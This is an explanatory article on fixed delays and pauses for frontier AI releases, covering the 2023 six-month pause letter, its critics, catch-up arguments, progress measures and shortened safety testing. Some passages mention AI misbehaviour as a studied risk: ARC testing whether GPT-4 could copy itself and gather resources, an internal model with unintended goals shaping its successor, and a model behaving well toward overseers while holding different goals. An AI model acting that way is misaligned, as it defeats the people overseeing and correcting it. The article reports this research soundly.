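# Six-month pauses and fixed delays for frontier AI releases

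## What a delay can block, and how much changes in six months

In AI policy, a delay is a period in which a developer holds off on a step it could already take with a model, such as training it, using it or offering it to customers. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In 2026, governments and companies began to impose delays of two weeks to several months on frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability at the time. Some were fixed delays, whose length is set in advance and does not depend on what testing finds.

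When the leading model changes every few weeks, whether a fixed delay is sensible depends on how much happens during the delay and which part of a developer's work it stops. Stopping training can have very different effects from stopping sales for the same length of time.

### From research to release

Work on a frontier model begins with research, in which staff test ideas about data, model design and training methods, mostly on small models. The first and most compute-intensive stage of building the model itself is pretraining, which can use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later training then makes the model usable. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

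The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. It affects the pace of the whole field because the staff use each new model to help build the next one. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, programs that do programming work over many steps, came to $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

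Developers often use a staged release, in which a small vetted group of outsiders gets the model first or gets a fuller version of it. In a public release, any customer can use the model in an app or through a programming interface. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

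The stages of successive models overlap. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already had a newer model internally when Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026. A delay therefore holds up one model at one stage while other models continue through the other stages.

| Delay | What it blocks | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on pretraining | New training runs above a stated size or capability | Research, later training of existing models, internal use, releases |
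| Pause on later training | Further training of the models it covers | Research, pretraining, use of existing models |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained model for a given purpose, usually AI research, for a minimum number of days | Training of other models, research with older ones |
| Release delay | Public release of a finished model | Everything inside the company |
| Staged release | Public access to the full model | Everything inside the company, and use by vetted outsiders |

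A pause on training doesn't stop all progress, even though it sounds like the most complete of these delays. The developer keeps receiving chips, collecting data and coming up with ideas, so it may move faster than before once the pause ends. This catch-up effect is often called overhang. If the pause binds only one company, its rivals can also continue training.

Existing laws mostly apply at release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* gives two examples. The EU AI Act requires evaluations, risk assessment and some cybersecurity before offering in the EU a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before publicly deploying a model trained with more than 10^26. Neither law sets a fixed waiting period, but both can delay a release without, on this account, delaying the development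 work behind it.

A post on AI Futures Notes, a blog from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that delaying only public release may do harm. A model in internal use helps build its successor, and so helps determine what the successor will be like. If the internal model has goals its developers did not intend, a safety check at the successor's public release may come too late. Meanwhile, the gap grows between the capabilities a developer uses itself and those available to the public. Outsiders then learn late what the technology can do, and the power it confers stays in few hands. The post recommends delaying public release only if development and internal deployment are delayed too.

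The post concedes most of the serious arguments on the other side. A release delay probably lowers the near-term risk from the first models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Public release also gives rivals a research tool and outputs to train on, which speeds up the field and shrinks the leader's margin. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release and holds the conclusion only tentatively. But a delay that covers only release does not stop a model from contributing to AI research, and that part of the argument holds even for a reader who doubts the whole AI takeover scenario.

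### Two measures of pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages their successful times. It runs the model six times on every task. Then it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

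The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. A model does not have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but that estimate predates its March 2026 correction of an error in its calculations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology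 Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot.

By May 2026, models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A set with few tasks of that length cannot distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results were uneven, as Newsroom America reports. Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

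Doublings of the time horizon in different years need not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rises, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

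The gap between tests and real work is even larger. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favor, and about nine minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, though OpenAI's own figures show that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much work a model can take over, though a better one to how fast models improve at tasks with checkable answers.

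The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research institute Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and two models from November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now have the highest scores. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives a slightly higher rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

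The ECI has no 16-hour ceiling, but it shares the time horizon's other weakness. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Points on the index also don't represent fixed amounts of ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do.

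The two measures give consistent rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, one doubling takes a little over four months.

### What a delay gives up if everything stops

If the time horizon doubles every T days, then over a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(d/T)

If the doubling time T is four months (122 days), a 182-day delay spans about one and a half doublings, which is a factor of roughly 2.8 (2^1.5). The table gives this factor for four delay lengths at three doubling times: METR's 89 days, four months, and the older pace of about seven months (207 days). The last column converts the same delays into ECI points, at 14 points a year.

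| Length of delay | T = 89 days | T = 122 days | T = 207 days | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.12x | 1.08x | 1.05x | 0.5 |
| 42 days | 1.39x | 1.27x | 1.15x | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.35x | 3.5 |
| 182 days | 4.1x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 7.0 |

Epoch's 90% interval for the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, almost six points. Two weeks of progress is half a point and six weeks is 1.6 points, both too small to detect in a single model's score. Six months of progress would be easier to detect. Growth has also sped up, so 90 days at a four-month doubling time contain nearly as much of it as six months did at a doubling time of 207 days.

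These factors describe what a delay forgoes only if all progress stops, at every developer and stage, and none of the delays above does that. During a release delay the developer keeps working, so the factor is closer to an estimate of how far the private frontier moves while the public waits. Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and the public still could not use it four months later, when AI Futures Notes published its post. With a four-month doubling time, that wait equals one doubling. If a single company pauses training, the formula gives an upper limit on what that company forgoes, before any catch-up effect, and the field forgoes less.

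T may also be getting shorter. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On Anthropic's internal index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. If the time horizon also began growing about twice as fast, T would fall from four months to two, and the horizon would double three times in six months, an eightfold increase.

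That last step deserves little weight, because it applies a result about one company's index to a different measure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who found the report to be "missing too much." The cause is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in computing power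 does not. Still, even a modest acceleration creates a difficulty for any rule written in days, because AI would advance further in that number of days than it did when the rule was written.

### Six months in 2023 and six months in 2026

Epoch's table of scores allows a more direct comparison that doesn't rely on a doubling time. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, with a score of 126.2. Epoch lists 29 more models from the next six months, and none scored higher. The closest were OpenAI's June revision of GPT-4, at 121.9, and Anthropic's Claude Instant, at 121.1. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to pass GPT-4, at the end of February 2024, by 0.3 points, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score.

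OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a score of 158.6. Within six months, GPT-5.5 Pro had passed it with 161.7 in April, and Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 162.5 in June. Epoch marks those two as records among releases up to early August. The count rises to five if it includes the standard GPT-5.5, which came out on the same day as the Pro version and beat the old record by about a tenth of a point, and the two leading releases of early September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of these five steps are smaller than the margin of error, but even the stricter count of two is clearly different from 2023.

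On this index, a ban on releasing anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back no products in the six months after GPT-4's launch. The same ban set at the level of GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 would have held back models from two companies within four months. The table covers only releases, so it doesn't show what developers had in training in 2023.

The change also began before 2026. Three models set records in the six months after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and four did in the six months after GPT-5 in August 2025. Comparisons with 2023 look dramatic because GPT-4 led for unusually long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, drawing on an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports that no later model has led the index for much more than three months. From February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a six-month delay is as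 long as three or four median leads.

Releases continued at that pace in the autumn of 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 on November 9. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a coding benchmark and trailed it slightly on a test of business workflows. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Which of these models led depended on the test. If only Fable 5.2 had been held for 30 days, it would have reached customers on December 9, 22 days after GPT-6.2 Astra.

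## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public about a week later.

### What the letter asked for

The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and should include "all key actors." If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

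During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, which were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Developers were also to help policymakers create regulators dedicated to AI, track large pools of computing power, set liability rules and fund safety research.

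The proposed pause mainly covered pretraining, so companies could have kept selling and improving GPT-4 and training weaker models. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the request concerned only the few developers able to train models more powerful than GPT-4.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly where the threshold lay. The institute suggested using compute, the total computation used in training, as a proxy for a model's power, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. The institute's policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next closest model, Minerva. If that was right, the pause would at first have restricted only OpenAI. Every other developer could have trained a model with several times as much compute as Minerva before reaching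 the limit.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind among them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that fake names on the early list included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who opposed the pause. The institute then began verifying names, and the count now stands at 31,810. The article also said that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million.

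The institute was less clear about how the pause would end. In the letter, six months is a minimum. In the FAQ, the pause lasts six months. In the policy paper, it lasts until the labs have protocols that ensure their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years. A critic could therefore cite the institute's own words to argue that the pause was too short or that it had no end.

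### The institute's case for six months

The argument is that competition rewards companies for building quickly, while governments are slow to write rules and set up agencies. A pause at the frontier would give governments time to catch up or, in the policy paper's words, "hold the moving target still." The institute also suspected that the labs themselves would like a pause but could not risk stopping alone. A public commitment by all of them would remove that risk.

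The institute wrote in the FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months," and in the policy paper that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in that time. It defended the six-month figure on political grounds, arguing that the call for a pause could help build the will for slower measures. It pointed out that UNESCO had already used the letter to press member states on its AI ethics principles.

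The policy paper's recommendations show how large the shortfall was. The institute wanted mandatory outside audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, more safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. Most of these need legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it became law only in 2024.

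Technical work was also limited by the number of researchers. The paper estimated that about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, probably an underestimate, while AI had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022. Six months of work by 100 people is 50 researcher-years, which seems too little to have produced protocols that made every compliant system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A pause of exactly six months would have ended with most of the work unfinished, and the institute gave no rule for what should happen then.

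### Too short, or the wrong length

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger of uncontrolled AI since the early 2000s, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) accepted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, and he wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

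The institute's point about political will is a partial reply to Yudkowsky. A short pause can be a first step, and governments might accept one even if they would reject his version outright. But a short pause helps only if the six months produce something that lasts. If Yudkowsky is right about how hard the problem is, the companies would resume training understanding it no better than before.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked on his blog why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The institute's FAQ defines the threshold in terms of compute but does not explain the length. The institute never derived six months from an estimate of how long any particular task would take.

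In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed an alternative to a fixed-length pause. Developers would run specific tests for dangerous capabilities and pause only if a model failed them. The length of a pause would then not be arbitrary, and there might be many pauses instead of one. Both approaches require developers to stop when they are supposed to, but Schuett's also requires good tests.

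### The wrong target

The institute's letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots," and its authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI are already present and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. A longer extract in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* shows that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

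Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related argument on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They wrote that on misinformation, jobs and safety, the letter focused on speculative future harms instead of harms already under way. They also doubted that containment could work, because the cost of training language models was falling and many people already knew how to train them.

The institute replied that the two concerns are not mutually exclusive, and listed its support for the EU AI Act and for a US framework on managing AI risk. That is a fair reply on policy, since both sides wanted disclosure and liability, but a weaker defense of the pause. A government can require a company to disclose its training data or pay its data workers properly while the company trains its next model. Anyone who cares mostly about existing products gains little from six months without a larger model,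 because those products stay on sale.

### Impossible to enforce, harmful to progress

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up language models without government intervention, and he thought governments would set a bad precedent by pausing a technology they did not understand. LeCun joined him in a public discussion that April and argued for regulating products instead of research.

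Some critics overstated the scope of the proposed pause. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, described a six-month freeze on AI deployment and research. The letter did not cover existing products or most research, so the pause would have directly slowed progress less than that description suggests.

On enforcement, the institute's policy paper points out that governments can monitor compute more easily than ideas or talent, because training at GPT-4's scale took thousands of specialized chips over months and few companies make such chips. It proposes that cloud providers check who their large customers are and that chips alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. None of these measures was in place in April 2023, and building them would probably have taken longer than the pause. A "verifiable" pause starting immediately would therefore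 have depended largely on trusting the companies.

That September, the organizers of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum could not find anyone to argue for the plain six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants all considered AI dangerous, and many had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a six-month pause would have no effect. Some wanted to save the pause for just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted it to last until a regulator existed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concluded that the letter was a compromise between various positions, and that people signed it to show support for those positions.

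### The catch-up argument

The most developed objection concerns what happens when a pause ends. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for that debate, argued that a temporary stop would make later progress more sudden and therefore more dangerous. The argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on hardware and on software, meaning training methods and model designs.
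2. A cap on training runs restricts only the software side. Chip makers carry on, because games, science and business use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years.
3. The improvement accumulates. Chips would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after 20.
4. When the cap ends, developers can use all of that improvement at once, and capabilities jump.
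5. Researchers then have less time to find and correct faults in each new model, and can't rely on a well-tested model only slightly weaker than the new one to help them.

Lifting the cap gradually would soften the fourth step. But Belrose expected political pressure to cause the pause to end hastily or haphazardly. Belrose also noted that even with a careful schedule, the chips available for training would improve faster than without a pause.

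The figures in the third step describe pauses of a decade or more. At the same rate, chips improve by about 15% in six months (2^(0.5/2.5) ≈ 1.15), which is too small a jump in computing power to worry about.

Other inputs grow faster. In the comments on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, one reader estimated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause. The reader assumed 64 times more computing power per dollar, another factor of 64 from better algorithms, and a factor of eight from larger budgets. Together these would make the training run effectively about 32,000 times larger. The hardware figure looks far too high, since Belrose's rate gives a factor of only 2.3 over three years. But even if all the reader's assumptions hold and growth is steady, the factor for six months is less than six. For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly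 70 times the compute of GPT-3, by the estimate in the institute's policy paper, not counting any improvement in algorithms.

All of this growth would also have happened without a pause. Catching up would at most bring AI to the level it would have reached anyway, and the harm in Belrose's argument comes from making that progress in less time. Six months of progress was a modest amount in 2023. It would be more at the faster pace of 2026, so the objection is more serious for a six-month pause now than it was then.

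### What piles up and what does not

Whether a developer can return to its old path after a pause depends on what the pause kept it from doing. Zach Stein-Perlman contrasted two simple models in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In one, developers jump back to the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so everything is delayed by the length of the pause. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not claim to know where.

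He doubts a full return mainly because developers learn from each large training run. A run goes better if the developer completed one a tenth of the size the year before. A company that can't train a stronger model also misses out on the revenue, staff, usage data and faster research that the model would bring.

| Input | During a six-month cap on the largest training runs |
|---|---|
| Chips | Makers keep producing and improving them |
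| Algorithms | Researchers keep testing ideas on models below the cap, but can't test those that only work at larger scale |
| Money | Budgets can accumulate, unless investors expect the cap to last |
| Experience with larger runs | Developers gain none |
| Revenue and user data from stronger models | Developers gain none |
| Safety research on stronger models | Researchers have no such models to study |

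*Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause can shrink the inputs themselves. If the largest customers stop scaling up, chip makers have less reason to build factories and design better chips, investors put in less money, and fewer people enter the field. Commenters replied that chips have many other buyers, that companies would still need them to run existing models, and that spending on chip development would take years to fall because of existing commitments. For a six-month pause, the commenters' argument is stronger, because hardly anyone changes career or cancels a factory over so short a delay if they believe it will end on time. So the inputs keep growing during a short pause, but have little time to do so.

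How the pause ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Stein-Perlman points out that developers can't catch up if the limit stays in place and they can't evade it. He advised policymakers to plan for what follows a cap, for example with safety audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises slowly. A delay that expires on a fixed date includes neither. The limit disappears suddenly, which makes catch-up possible, and the only protection is that developers have little to catch up on. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, though critical of Belrose, agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits makes sudden progress more likely.

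History gives the argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that was interrupted by an outside event, then recovered quickly because its inputs had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it barely improved until 1963. Then drivers started using jet engines, which had been developed for aircraft in the meantime, and the record rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. The post concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, partly because governments seldom remove restrictions completely and because a ban damages the enthusiasm that attracts money and talent.

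Both reasons apply better to a ban of several years than to one of six months, and the search was for long interruptions. Graphs with one point a year would not show a six-month pause. The evidence makes a large jump after a long ban less likely than Belrose suggested, but it has little bearing on short ones.

Belrose's point about safety research does apply to short pauses. A pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well, meaning that they could get the models to do what their operators want. Belrose saw the years before GPT-3 as a warning, because researchers without capable models had produced theories that proved wrong or useless. Others replied that a model can behave well towards people who have power over it while having different goals, so GPT-4's good behavior was weak evidence that it was aligned.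 The participants did not settle this. But GPT-4 had been released only days before the letter appeared, and researchers would still have had plenty to learn from it after six months.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The institute pointed to biology in the 1970s when asked for a precedent. Scientists had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying it could escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

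In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These were mainly ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and ones that used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors. Scientists largely complied with the request, which was voluntary and narrower than the temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that AI Impacts describes.

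The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed on rules for resuming the research. They sorted experiments by risk, set a level of laboratory containment for each level of risk, and continued to rule out the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into formal guidelines for the research it funded.

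The wait lasted seven months, close to the six the institute asked for, but nobody had set its length in advance. Berg's committee asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The wait ended when the conference produced rules. This is much closer to the policy paper's version of the pause, which lasts until protocols exist, than to a pause that ends after six months regardless.

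The task was also easier because laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, with sealed cabinets and controlled air, and could adapt those methods. AI developers in 2023 had no comparable set of precautions and no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was. Recombinant DNA research was small and relied mostly on public money, so a few funders could enforce the rules that followed. AI developers were competing companies with products on the market and billions of dollars from investors.

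The moratorium does show that scientists can voluntarily stop promising work, and that a short stop need not ruin a field. The institute said the moratorium led to "huge progress in biotechnology" by increasing public trust, though the field might have advanced as far without it. The moratorium is not a good test of the catch-up argument either, because strict rules replaced it. AI Impacts notes that some of those rules have since been relaxed, but regulation is still tighter than it was before 1974.

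In a footnote to the letter, the institute listed four more precedents: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more deadly. The first three have been subject to long-term bans or strong taboos, not pauses. The US government did pause funding for some gain-of-function experiments in October 2014. The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such research.

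### What followed in the next six months

No major developer announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an MIT event that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. If his statement about GPT-5 was accurate, OpenAI, the leading developer, could have accepted a pause on its next large training run with little immediate disruption to its own schedule, much as the skeptics in the September debate assumed.

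Musk registered a new AI company in Nevada in early March, before the letter came out, and presented it to the public as xAI in July. Signing the letter was not strictly inconsistent with starting the company, since a new developer was far from being able to train anything beyond GPT-4. For the same reason, a pause at that threshold would have held back OpenAI without slowing xAI.

On May 30 the institute wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown," among the companies and thought competition had intensified. No model stronger than GPT-4 came out in the six months after its launch, but nothing suggests that the letter was the reason.

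There was more activity in policy. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. The letter probably helped to put the risks of advanced AI on the agenda. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed governments, and work on the EU law had begun two years earlier, so it is impossible to tell how much of this activity would have happened without the letter.

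The main result in the United States was a set of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. These commitments overlapped with what the institute wanted done during the pause, but they did not limit training or set a minimum time for the tests. In October, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. Their alternatives included an international consortium under democratic oversight and a global cap on computing power.

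The signatories' views of the result depended on what they had hoped for. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the institute that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears widely known and to see how people responded, and that the response exceeded his expectations. Governments' openness to discussion encouraged Bengio, while Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action." Marcus pointed out that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the legal and technical means to steer or halt development did not yet exist.

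By then the institute was asking for registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licenses that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no fixed length and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it.

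## Time for safety testing: GPT-4 and the models since

OpenAI had just spent about six months testing and tuning GPT-4 when the open letter calling for a six-month pause was published. By most accounts, testers have had far less time with later models. How much this matters depends on which parts of a safety review need that much time.

### Six months on GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. OpenAI says it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

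OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to red-team GPT-4, which means attacking it to find its faults. They worked in rounds, starting with an early version that had few safeguards. OpenAI changed the model in response to each round, and the experts tested it again. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4 had suggested a possible chemical weapon to him. With access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the weapon. OpenAI was able to block such answers before the wider release.

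Testing could take little of an expert's time. Lauren Kahn, who tested GPT-4 for security risks, spent about 10 hours on it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). If all 50 experts had done the same, they would have spent 500 hours in total, about three months of full-time work for one person. Much of the calendar time probably went into changing the model. In the launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI described six months of "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from ChatGPT as well as from the red team.

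Testers also did not have six months with the model the public got. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial test of the launch version on March 10, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found that the versions it tried could not. But ARC never had the final version, which was better at solving problems, and it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on ARC's own data. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both, so another month with the same access would not have made ARC's result reliable.

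Besides wanting time to find faults, OpenAI feared that launching GPT-4 would set off a race among developers. Forecasters it recruited predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce that risk.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and said the cut affected both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. The model was o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also relays complaints that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to see how dangerous they could become, and that it tested checkpoints (versions saved during development) instead of final models.

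OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Automation is a good answer for tests that software can run and score, but a weaker one for fine-tuning. OpenAI's defense on fine-tuning was that no agreed standard requires it.

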